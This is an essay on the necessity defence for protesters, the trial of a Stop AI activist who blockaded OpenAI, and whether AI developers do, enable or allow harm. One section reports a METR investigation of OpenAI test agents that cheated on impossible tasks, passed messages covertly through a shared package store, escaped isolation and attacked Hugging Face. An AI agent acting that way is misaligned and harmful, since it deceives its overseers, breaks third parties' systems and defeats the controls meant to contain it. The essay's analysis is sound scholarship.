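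Melley (2026) reported in *London judge sentences Palestine Action activists for raid at Israeli defense factory* that four activists broke into a British site of the arms company Elbit Systems and smashed equipment, hoping to disrupt the production of weapons that they feared would kill people in Gaza. They caused £1.2 million of damage, and a clash during the raid left a police officer with a broken back. In June 2026 Justice Jeremy Johnson sentenced them to several years in prison. He found a "terrorist connection" because they had aimed to stop the company operating or to force the government to stop it. He treated this attempt at coercion as making the crime more serious, even though the people the activists wanted to protect had no vote in Britain.

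### How the necessity defence works

The necessity defence allows a defendant to argue that a crime was the only way to avert a greater harm. A lost hiker who breaks into a cabin during a blizzard is a standard example. American federal courts generally require evidence of four things:

- The defendant chose the lesser of two evils.
- The harm was imminent.
- The defendant could reasonably expect the act to prevent it directly.
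- There was no legal alternative.

The judge usually considers this evidence first. If any element is missing, the judge can keep the defence from the jury, which then decides only whether the defendant broke the law.

*United States v. Schoon* (1991) made the necessity defence unavailable to many protesters in the federal courts of the western United States. About thirty people had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, where they splashed fake blood and obstructed work to protest against American aid to El Salvador. The appeal court said that necessity can never excuse "indirect" civil disobedience, in which people break a law that is not itself the object of their protest. It reasoned that a policy lawfully adopted by Congress is not a harm merely because the defendants oppose it. The court added that the protest could not stop the aid unless Congress also changed its policy, and that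 the protesters always had a legal alternative because they could petition Congress.

The claim about petitions is the least convincing. Nobody would tell the hiker to write to the cabin's owner, because a letter could not arrive in time. A legal alternative should have some prospect of working, but a court that counts every petition as an alternative never has to consider whether it could have worked. The claim about causes is sounder, but it defeats the defence for protesters who follow Rawls. He wanted them to address the public and leave it free to refuse, so their act prevents nothing by itself. Protesters who physically stop the danger can more plausibly claim to have prevented it, but they look more coercive and may receive a heavier sentence.

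*Schoon* concerned a government policy, aid to El Salvador that Congress had voted for, so its reasoning does not apply straightforwardly to a private company. If no public body has approved a company's activity, a judge who hears evidence about its dangers is not overruling a vote. But a judge could still say that the legislature knew of the danger and chose not to forbid the activity.

### Protests against nuclear power, war and fossil fuels

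Four prosecutions show how much the outcome can depend on the exact defence and on who decides. Two ended in appeal rulings, *State v. Warshow* in Vermont and *R v Jones* in Britain. The others were the 2008 trial over the Kingsnorth power station in England and a 2018 pipeline trial in Minnesota.

| Case | What the protesters did | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Warshow* (1979) | Blocked the gate of the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant to prevent its restart after refuelling and repairs | Vermont's supreme court upheld their trespass convictions | They had not shown an imminent danger |
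| *R v Jones* (2006) | Entered British military sites to hinder the invasion of Iraq | The House of Lords rejected their argument that they were preventing a crime | A war of aggression was not a crime in English domestic law |
| Kingsnorth (2008) | Climbed a coal power station's chimney and painted on it | The jury acquitted all six | Juries give no reasons; the six said they were protecting property from climate change |
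| Minnesota pipeline trial (2018) | Closed emergency valves on oil pipelines | The judge acquitted all three before the defence began | The prosecution had not proved damage to the pipeline |

*Warshow* is the closest case to version B. The defendants had warned of radiation, nuclear waste and a possible accident. The majority replied that people have time to use legal means against long-term hazards. It also limited the necessity defence to harm that is reasonably certain to occur, and the protesters had acted against the mere chance of an accident. Under that test, residents could never plead necessity in version B, where the chance of an accident on any day is about 1 in 36 million. In version A, the deaths are certain enough, at about eight a month, but a judge could say that the residents had time to lobby because the deaths continue year after year.

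Requiring imminence makes sense if the law can respond once a danger draws near, but less sense for an accident that gives no warning. The Model Penal Code (1962), a template that the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures, has no separate imminence requirement in its version of the defence, but withholds the defence when the legislature has plainly excluded it. A concurring judge in *Warshow* reasoned similarly that lawmakers had already chosen to permit nuclear power. This fits the argument from disagreement better than a rule about timing does, because the judge defers to a public decision.

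In *R v Jones*, the protesters relied on a statute that lets people use reasonable force to prevent crime. Lord Hoffmann agreed that the statute did not cover aggression, and argued more generally that citizens of a state with working courts and police should normally call on those institutions instead of using force themselves. He also described a bargain that he thought Britain had long observed, in which protesters avoid excessive damage and accept the penalty, while police and courts act with restraint and take conscientious motives into account.

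The Kingsnorth defendants relied on a more generous rule. Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person has a lawful excuse for damaging property if she does so to protect other property, and honestly believes that it needs immediate protection and that her means are reasonable. The climate scientist James Hansen testified for the defence. The same defence had failed in *R v Hill and Hall* (1989), where two women had planned to cut the fence of an American base because they thought the base would attract a Soviet nuclear attack. The Court of Appeal found the link between cutting the fence and protecting their neighbours' homes too remote. The acquittal of the Kingsnorth six shows that their jury accepted the plea, or at least would not convict, but it set no precedent, and another jury could have convicted them on the same evidence.

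English judges have since narrowed what such juries may consider. According to Just Stop Oil (2026), a group that campaigned against new oil and gas licences, a judge in Oxford ruled out two defences before the trial of two supporters who had sprayed orange paint on a university building. They could not argue that a conviction would be disproportionate or that they believed the owner would have consented. He suggested he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty. Lord Hoffmann's bargain may also be weakening. Montague (2026), in *Prison 'used more' for climate, genocide activists*, describes a report that counts 286 cases of climate and Palestine protesters going to prison in Britain since 2019. A campaign group co-published the report, and the total includes people held before trial, so it is not a count of sentences for peaceful protest.

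The Minnesota case came closer than most to a full trial of the necessity defence. In October 2016, five activists known as the Valve Turners closed valves on pipelines in four states and waited for the police. Stephenson (2018), in *This Landmark Trial of Climate Activists*, describes their open letter to President Obama, in which they said that no plausible legal means could end the use of tar-sands oil and coal in time. The Minnesota judge let the defendants argue necessity, and the state's appeal failed. But he acquitted them because the prosecution had not proved its case, so the jury never considered the defence. In Washington State, a judge barred another of the five, Ken Ward, from arguing necessity, and a jury convicted him of burglary. An appeal court reversed the conviction in *State v. Ward* (2019). Ward had campaigned for decades by legal means, and the court thought a jury should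 have decided whether he could reasonably believe that he had no legal options left.

### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

San Francisco held its first trial over a blockade of an AI company in June 2026. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, belongs to Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent international ban on AI development. On Saturday 22 February 2025, when the offices were closed, she and other members went to the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Another member, Guido Reichstadter, locked a steel chain through the front door handles. According to KQED, he said the group had "the right of necessity" to take non-violent action against an imminent threat to their lives.

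The protesters sat down in front of the door, and OpenAI called the police. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) gives the prosecution's account. Officers told the group that it was on private property but could keep protesting if it moved a few feet to the public pavement. Kaufmyn and the others refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

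Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She did not deny what she had done. Her co-defendants were Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, a founder of Stop AI, and all three hoped to use the trial to publicise their cause. In November 2025 an investigator for their defence served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena on stage at a theatre. A judge quashed it the next month. Kirchner had left the group by then, and the group said he had assaulted a member and might seek a weapon to use against AI company employees. He missed a court hearing and disappeared. Police arrested Reichstadter again in December for allegedly returning to OpenAI in breach of a court order.

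Kaufmyn was therefore the first of them to face a jury. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that on the opening day, 1 June, she said her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would ask the court to allow the necessity defence. She expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge agreed and less if he did not. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about advanced AI, testified for her. The jury convicted her on all four counts, and the District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June.

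Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that, according to Mishaan, Judge Michael Begert dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of free-speech concerns. On 22 June Begert sentenced Kaufmyn, who had faced up to a year in jail, to 14 days, of which she would serve seven. He also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her term began on 14 August, and news reports described her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

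### Whether the jury considered necessity

It is unclear whether Judge Begert instructed the jury on necessity. Neither the District Attorney's statement nor Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence mentions such an instruction. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, says that the jury was not convinced that Kaufmyn's fears justified breaking the law. That would suggest that the jurors considered the question, but this may be only an inference from the verdict.

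Russell's appearance is better evidence that the judge allowed some form of the argument, since an AI expert could say little about whether she had trespassed. Kaufmyn also said that the verdict surprised her, given his testimony. By contrast, NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that a few weeks earlier a federal judge had barred Russell from discussing extinction in a civil trial, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Still, a judge can hear an expert and then decide, once all the evidence is in, that it does not support an instruction. The verdict came after little more than a week, close to what Kaufmyn had predicted for a trial with the defence, but this does not settle the matter either.

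Russell's testimony may also have been relevant to Kaufmyn's state of mind. *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, a summary by the law firm Duane Morris, describes the appeal of an activist whose trial judge had limited what he could tell the jury. The appeal court held that he had no necessity defence because, as animallaw.info explains, he had planned his actions in advance and was not responding to an emergency. But an honest but mistaken belief that necessity made his conduct lawful could show that he lacked the specific intent required for some of the charges. Those charges included trespass with intent to interfere with a business, which Kaufmyn also faced. No report of her trial mentions this argument.

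The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety "as a means to an end". If the jurors received no instruction on the necessity defence, they decided only whether Kaufmyn had committed the offences. If they did, they may have accepted that AI could kill everyone and still convicted her, because California requires defendants to prove every element of the defence.

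Kaufmyn's best argument would have been the size of the harm, since a locked door on a Saturday is trivial compared with human extinction. Imminence would have been harder to prove. She spoke of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, which is soon by a government's standards, but a court expects an emergency. Causation would have been harder still. A chain on an empty office could hardly delay OpenAI's research, so the protest could work mainly by persuading other people, and the judges in *Schoon* rejected that indirect route. The defence would also have required her to link the blockade to preventing a particular harm, but in an interview from jail for Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she mentioned surveillance, job losses and suicides as well as extinction.

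Kaufmyn could also have protested legally on the pavement a few feet away. Her lawyer could have answered that a legal protest would not have given her a legal way to stop OpenAI. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt anyone could win a lawsuit to halt AI development before a disaster. That leaves legislation, and after her sentencing Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was turning its attention to San Francisco's City Hall, because elected officials are "the ones that need to stop those companies". A prosecutor could quote this as proof that she had a legal alternative all along, though it might not work in time.

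Her protest fits Rawls's account better than it fits the necessity defence. She acted openly, hurt nobody, said beforehand that she was willing to accept the consequences, and left OpenAI and the public free to ignore her. But she could not point to an injustice that would be clear to people who do not share her estimate of the danger.

### Other protests at AI companies

Protesters in Washington had more familiar complaints. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reports that on 10 August 2026 more than 30 students spent two hours occupying the lobby of the building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. Police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The climate group Sunrise Movement and a group called QuitGPT organised the protest, and one student spoke of jobs, clean water and the political influence of technology companies. Rawls would have seen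 injustice more easily in companies buying elections than in a disputed chance of extinction, because political equality is among his basic liberties.

Fortune (2026) reports that Pause AI, which opposes AI development, rejects lawbreaking, and that the founders of Stop AI split from the group over this. Both groups condemned the attempted firebombing of Altman's San Francisco home in April 2026 and said the suspect had never been a member.

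Others have gone on hunger strike, which generally breaks no law. In 2025 Reichstadter fasted for 30 days outside the San Francisco headquarters of the AI company Anthropic. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him and call for an end to AI development. He received no reply and stopped when his body began to fail. Günther Anders dismissed hunger strikes because they harm only the striker, but on Rawls's view that is much of their appeal, since the striker coerces nobody by force. In late November 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, began another hunger strike outside the same company. Pho (2026) reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that he was on his tenth day on 2 December.

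## Who does, enables or allows the harm when a developer deploys a dangerous system

The jury could convict Wynd Kaufmyn without deciding whether OpenAI was doing, enabling or allowing harm to her or anyone else. People who want to justify stronger resistance to an AI company do have to decide this, because many philosophers think we may do more to stop someone from killing us than to make someone save us. Most of the usual examples involve one person and one boulder. But if an AI model ever contributes to thousands of deaths, engineers will have trained it, executives released it, investors paid for it and officials let them. The request that led to the deaths may have come from a user none of them had met.

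### Three tests for a chain of agents

One test comes from Foot, who counted people as doing harm if they start a harmful sequence of events or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. The plant's operator in version A does both.

Starting a sequence can look like removing a barrier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Schaffer points out that in many guns, pulling the trigger works by removing a barrier, yet nobody thinks that a gunman merely clears the way for the bullet. Samuel Rickless treats removing a barrier as a way of allowing harm, but he says that someone who pulls a lever to open the trapdoor under an innocent man on a gallows starts the sequence and does harm, because nothing was threatening to kill the man until then.

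Jeff McMahan thinks that someone who removes a barrier to an existing threat merely allows the harm if she provided the barrier herself and it either needs her continued effort or has not yet begun to work. In his example, a man jumps from a burning building and a firefighter quickly sets up a net below. If the man's enemy snatches the net away, the enemy kills him. If the firefighter moves it to catch five other people, she only lets him die, because she provided the net and nobody has landed in it yet.

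The remaining test is whether another person's free choice came between the agent and the harm. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that people usually trace a harm back no further than a free, informed and deliberate act intended to cause it. If Ann drops a lighted cigarette in dry bracken and Ben pours petrol on the dying flames to burn down the forest, we say Ben, not Ann, caused the forest fire.

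This rule has exceptions. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in an English house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief walked in. The court made the decorator pay for what the thief took, because the decorator had a duty to guard against theft. An intervening choice also counts for less if the person making it is a child, or acts under a delusion or a threat.

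### Enabling as a category of its own

Barry and Øverland, who count Sue as enabling harm when she removes the rock, think people should sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. The plant's supplier might therefore have to give up a profitable contract to avoid enabling deaths, although a stranger would not have to spend as much to prevent them. Matthew Hanser also recognises a third category, but thinks that preventing someone's rescue is no worse than allowing harm unless the means of rescue belongs to somebody else.

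Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, tested whether other people draw the same distinctions. They ran three experiments, each with 240 people in the United States recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read one of eight short stories in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom, so each story had 30 readers. The stories differed in John's part in the injury and in whether he knew what would happen and could easily have avoided it.

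In the first experiment, participants could choose only between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". When John knowingly removed a rock that would have stopped the cart, 63% said he did harm, but only 20% said so when he could not have known about Tom. The second experiment added "enabling harm" as an answer. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

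| What John does | Did he know? | Doing | Allowing | Enabling | Should compensate (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | Yes | 80% | 7% | 13% | 6.2 |
| Pushes the cart | No | 33% | 13% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Removes a rock that would have stopped it | Yes | 33% | 30% | 37% | 5.9 |
| Removes a rock that would have stopped it | No | 13% | 23% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape | Yes | 33% | 13% | 53% | 6.0 |
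| Puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape | No | 7% | 17% | 77% | 2.6 |
| Fails to put a rock in the cart's way | Yes | 3% | 77% | 20% | 4.3 |
| Fails to put a rock in the cart's way | No | 3% | 80% | 17% | 2.6 |

When John knew what would happen, participants thought he owed Tom about as much for moving a rock as for pushing the cart. When he did not know, they thought he owed no more for moving the rock than for failing to stop the cart. Barry and colleagues conclude that people treat enabling harm as a separate category, which they judge like doing harm when the enabler is at fault and like allowing harm when the enabler is innocent.

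This is reasonable evidence about compensation but weaker evidence for the category itself. More than half of those who read that John innocently pushed the cart called this enabling, although he started it rolling. Those who read that he knowingly removed the rock split almost evenly among the three answers. Some participants may have chosen "enabling" as a milder word for someone they did not blame. Earlier experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that people are more likely to describe bad behaviour as doing harm. So in an argument about an AI company, people will tend to say that it does harm if they already consider it reckless, and to choose a milder word if they trust it.

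### Stopping a danger one has created

A person can start a harm and later fail to stop it. Suppose a woman puts poison in a teapot one morning, and a man drinks from that teapot every afternoon. She still has time to warn him. If she says nothing and he dies, she has failed to prevent a death, as a bystander might, but she has also killed him. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm.

Jason Hanna argues that staying silent falls between doing harm and allowing it. If the woman must choose between warning the man and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems that she must warn him, so her duty is stronger than a bystander's. But suppose that five people are about to drink the tea, and she can warn them only by driving over an unconscious person on a narrow mountain path. It seems that she may not do this. If staying silent were as bad as killing the five, killing one person to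 avoid it should be permissible.

Ingmar Persson doubts that anyone can justify this middle position. He thinks it self-indulgent to care more about the deaths one would be responsible for than about other deaths. The woman could answer that she is thinking of the man, who has a complaint against her that he does not have against anyone else who fails to warn him. Unruh proposes in *Letting Climate Change* (2021) that we treat these cases as unusual ways of allowing harm, where the agent has an extra reason to stop her own conduct from hurting people. She argues that such cases are common. A country deciding whether to limit the damage from its past emissions is in the same position as the woman with the teapot.

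A developer that releases a model in January and learns in June that it is dangerous is in that position too, even if the release was blameless. It may be tempted to compensate by reducing some other risk. Suppose its model adds 1 in 100,000 to everybody's yearly chance of dying from an engineered disease, and it funds a flu vaccine that lowers everybody's yearly chance of death by the same amount. Nobody's prospects are worse than before, so a contractualist who looks only at prospects would find no grounds for complaint.

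Offsetting, which Unruh counts among the hard cases for the doctrine of doing and allowing, is more convincing in some forms than in others. Someone who emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and removes a tonne from the air has the best claim to have offset the risk. John Broome argued in *Climate Matters* (2012) that she does no harm, because she leaves the atmosphere as it was. The developer's flu vaccine leaves the engineered disease as dangerous as ever, and the people the disease kills might not be the ones the vaccine saved. A vaccine against the engineered disease would be much closer to removing the tonne, because it would stop the sequence that the developer helped to start. Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity accept in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022) that pairing a risky act with one that reduces risk sometimes makes the combination permissible and sometimes does not.

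### When a user misuses a model

Several lawsuits concern users who allegedly hurt others after long exchanges with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit alleging that OpenAI knew a woman's stalker was dangerous. It also reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, planned to subpoena the company over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University.

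Even if the allegation about the gunman is true, he started the shooting, and his choice to do so intervened between OpenAI's actions and the harm to the victims. OpenAI enabled the harm if ChatGPT gave him real help, but it may not have contributed at all if ChatGPT told him only what he already knew. The seriousness of the enabling depends on what OpenAI knew. With most users, a developer is like the publisher of a book that somebody later uses as a club. Once its staff have identified a particular user as dangerous, it is more like a country that sells arms to a dictator.

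A developer with hundreds of millions of users may also be almost certain that some of them will misuse its model, though it cannot say which, just as the operator in version A cannot name its victims. Unlike in version A, the harm depends on another person's choice, but the developer can foresee such choices and design its model to refuse dangerous requests. If it promises the public that the model will refuse them, it takes on something like the decorator's duty to lock the door.

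The test of free choice is even weaker if the chatbot helped shape the choice. If a conversation strengthened a stalker's delusion, his decision was not fully informed, so the company cannot rely on it as it could on a clear-headed criminal's decision. The comparison with arms sales may therefore understate the chatbot's contribution, because a gun does not persuade its owner to fire.

Florida has since sued OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*, the state treats ChatGPT as a defective product and a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or obstructs the public. This approach focuses more on what the company made and sold than on what each user chose to do with it. A finding that the product was defective would not settle whether OpenAI did harm or enabled it.

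### When a model acts against its instructions

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for example by writing and running code. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI paid no fee, but it provided free use of its models, set the investigation's scope and could redact non-public information.

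OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It gave each agent a target and told it to use only one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for about 30% to 40% of targets, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. They wrongly believed that a grader would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating.

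Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The agents joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. The version of the report on the forum LessWrong describes one agent that refused to take part after identifying the activity as malicious.

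OpenAI had some warning. On 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to the same store and were using it to exchange messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, switched to a fresh copy of the store and approved a restart on 7 July. Agents were leaving messages again the next day. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose filters against cyberattacks OpenAI had switched off for the test.

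OpenAI started this sequence, since nothing was threatening Hugging Face until OpenAI launched the agents. The isolation and the filters were OpenAI's own barriers, but owning them does not help the company's defence as owning the net helps the firefighter's, because she had not created the danger. OpenAI is more like a zoo that leaves its own tiger's cage open, which cannot defend itself by saying that it owns the cage.

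The difficult question is whether the agents' decisions count as free choices that came between OpenAI and the break-in. If they do, OpenAI enabled the harm. If the agents are more like machinery, an unbroken process runs from OpenAI to Hugging Face, and OpenAI did the harm itself.

Philosophers have discussed this question mainly using examples about cars. Quinn thought people can do harm through an object without moving. For example, a passenger does harm if he could stop a train but lets it run over someone because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn required that the passenger control the train and intend what it does. By that standard OpenAI did no harm, because it did not intend the break-in. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, thinks intention is unnecessary. If a driver is too frightened to swerve when her car skids towards a pedestrian, we still say she does harm, because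 we treat the car almost as part of her body.

Woollard does not think this settles what to say about driverless cars. Duncan Purves and others hold that such machines do not act for reasons and are closer to natural disasters than to people. Christian List thinks they could be agents with beliefs and desires, and that engineers could even design them to be morally responsible. Sven Nyholm suggests that when people can adjust a machine and switch it off, we should treat them as supervising it and hold them responsible. Woollard believes we may have to adopt new conventions, as people once did for ordinary cars, though some would be better than others. She rejects any convention that lets a driverless car run over a trapped pedestrian to get its passenger to hospital.

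Excusing OpenAI because the agents made their own choices would be a poor rule. Companies would bear less responsibility the more capable they made their agents, and the victims could not punish the agents or collect damages from them. Hugging Face would also have no reason to accept the rule, since it had no say in what the agents were or where they ran. Even if the agents are responsible for what they did, OpenAI may be too. The law often makes employers pay for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work, including some the employer had forbidden.

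California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls its conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (YAC News, 2026) adds that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing but publicly reported only 27 cases. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warnings for six weeks and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable".

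OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. His first point may help show that the company was no worse than its competitors, but it also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the agents to misbehave. What OpenAI knew matters because, if Barry and colleagues' participants are typical, people judge someone who knowingly enables harm almost as severely as someone who does it.

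### When a company keeps a dangerous model in use

In the press release *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT while suppressing internal safety warnings. Most people use a chatbot by sending requests to computers that the developer runs. A company that knows its model is dangerous and still answers those requests every day keeps a harmful sequence going, in Foot's sense, even if it says that it is only failing to act. An executive who decides to do nothing is more like a driver who does not swerve than like a bystander.

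Switching the model off could also hurt people, for example if hospitals had come to rely on it. Under McMahan's conditions, the company would seem merely to be allowing those harms, since it provided the service itself and the service needs its continued effort. It could reduce them by giving notice, if the danger left time for that. The comparison with the woman on the mountain path does not excuse the company from withdrawing its model, because she would have to run somebody over, while the company would only have to stop helping.

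If the company has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw the copies. It can still warn people, help victims defend themselves and refrain from releasing a more dangerous version. After that, it is no longer doing anything it could stop, and the question becomes whether it should have released the model at all.

A company might instead keep a dangerous model to itself but guard it badly. If criminals steal the model and use it to harm people, the company can say that the criminals chose to do so. The decorator's case shows why that may not be much of a defence, and his was stronger than the company's because he had not made the jewellery. A closer comparison would be a laboratory that grows a deadly virus and leaves the freezer unlocked. The laboratory enables whatever a thief does with the virus, both by growing it and by leaving the freezer unlocked.

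### Regulators, investors and staff

The legal theorists Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule deny that a government can ever merely allow harm. They argue that a state always chooses between packages of policies, each consisting of things it does. If it knowingly picks the package that leads to more murders, they say, it is as involved in the additional deaths as it would be in an execution. On this view, a government that decided not to regulate AI would do whatever harm regulation would have prevented.

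Adam Hosein disagrees in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*. He accepts that a state has to act whatever it chooses, but thinks this doesn't settle whether it does harm. A driver who has mounted the pavement can kill a pedestrian by failing to turn the wheel. Conversely, a state that fails to prevent a murder may have been acting in other ways, but the murderer is the one who kills. Hosein adds that failing to forbid an act is not the same as authorising it, especially when the state holds back out of respect for people's rights. Officials have special duties to protect citizens, but also special duties not to harm them, so he thinks the balance between the two is unchanged.

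On Hosein's view, the answer differs between officials, though any of them may be to blame. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the state's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Legislators who left out such a requirement allowed later harms that a report might have prevented. Repealing an existing requirement would have been more like waiving the plant's safety rule. An official who signs a licence for a particular model authorises it, and a ministry that pays for its training supplies the means.

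Investors supply money, which is also a means. Someone who puts $1 billion into a developer so that it can train a larger model contributes to whatever risk that model creates. Someone who buys existing shares from another shareholder gives the developer nothing directly, although she may gain a vote on what it does. A saver whose pension fund holds the shares may not know that it does. Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), a complaint that the group's lawyers drafted in a California case, lists OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, up to ten unidentified employees and up to ten unidentified investors as defendants. Listing people in a complaint does not show what each of them did, and the tests must be applied to each person separately.

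Staff differ in how directly they contribute to the danger. Engineers who train the model help create it, and executives who order the release take part even more directly. A cleaner or payroll clerk helps the company to exist, but has no more to do with the risk than a grocer who sells the engineers lunch. A safety engineer's work is one of the barriers against harm. If she resigns in protest, she withdraws protection that she provided and that depended on her continued effort, so by McMahan's conditions she only allows what follows. But she helps bring the danger about if she signs a safety report that she knows is false.

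### Opinion polls and consent

A developer might admit that it creates a risk but say that the public has consented to that risk, while its opponents might say that the public has refused. Either side could cite opinion polls. Suppose that in one poll most adults said they were worried about AI and thought it was developing too fast, while a small minority wanted it to develop faster.

The majority's answers would not be a refusal. A woman may worry that AI could threaten human survival and still want companies to develop it because she hopes it will cure her daughter's illness. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want it to slow down rather than stop. The poll would also be about AI in general, whereas a person refuses a particular risk from a particular company. She can do that only if someone asks her.

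A developer also could not treat the minority's answers as consent. The minority cannot accept a danger on the majority's behalf, and they would not have waived even their own claims, because telling a pollster that AI is too slow is not agreeing to a stated chance of death. Using a chatbot doesn't show agreement either, since a person who never uses one faces the same danger if it is a shared-fate risk. Such a poll would make it unreasonable for a company to presume that everybody would agree if asked, and would give legislators a good reason to hold the kind of public decision that could settle how much risk to permit.

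### Which facts would settle a dispute

People who disagree about whether a company did, enabled or allowed a harm may disagree only about what happened. After the Hugging Face attack, METR set out questions that an independent investigation of such an incident should answer. They include which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether particular rounds of training had reinforced the misbehaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

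How OpenAI trained its agents bears most directly on who started the sequence. If the company had rewarded them for getting around obstacles, it would have contributed more to the break-in than if the behaviour had appeared without warning. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. The terms of the investigation did not let Wijk and colleagues pursue this. Records from 26 June to 7 July would show who at OpenAI knew that agents had escaped their limits, and what those people believed when they approved the restart. In a case of misuse, the conversation would show what help the model gave, and the company's internal alerts would show whether anybody had noticed the user. If someone removed a safeguard, the victims might be able to show that they had a claim to it by pointing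 to a contract, a licence condition or a public promise.

Some disagreements would remain after all of this. Colombo, in a thesis on the distinction between doing and allowing, argues that where the line falls depends partly on what people expect of one another, and that there may not always be a fact of the matter. There may be none about whether an AI agent's decision can count as a free choice. But what OpenAI knew in early July is a matter of fact, and California's suit may make more of the evidence public. According to YAC News, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents.

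## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

A developer may admit that it is endangering people and still say they would be in at least as much danger if it stopped, because another company would build the same thing. An arms dealer reasons this way when he says the dictator would have bought the guns elsewhere. AI companies often use a stronger version of this replaceability argument. They say the other builder would be less careful, so they make everyone safer by building it first.

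This argument helped start several AI companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 former OpenAI staff who worried about safety founded Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk founded xAI.

### Carlsmith's case for building something he would rather ban

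The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument in November 2025, when he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. He thinks the technology such companies are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could be the cause. He also thinks that nobody has an adequate plan for safely building superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities), and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

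Carlsmith also denies that better medicine and faster economic growth currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. He suspects that even selfish people would do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learn how to make it safer. The only justification he finds viable is that someone else may build it anyway. He would like governments and companies to prevent everyone from building it until they understand it far better. While others can still build it, he doubts that Anthropic should shut down on its own, because a careful company at the forefront can study dangerous models, publish what it finds and press for regulation.

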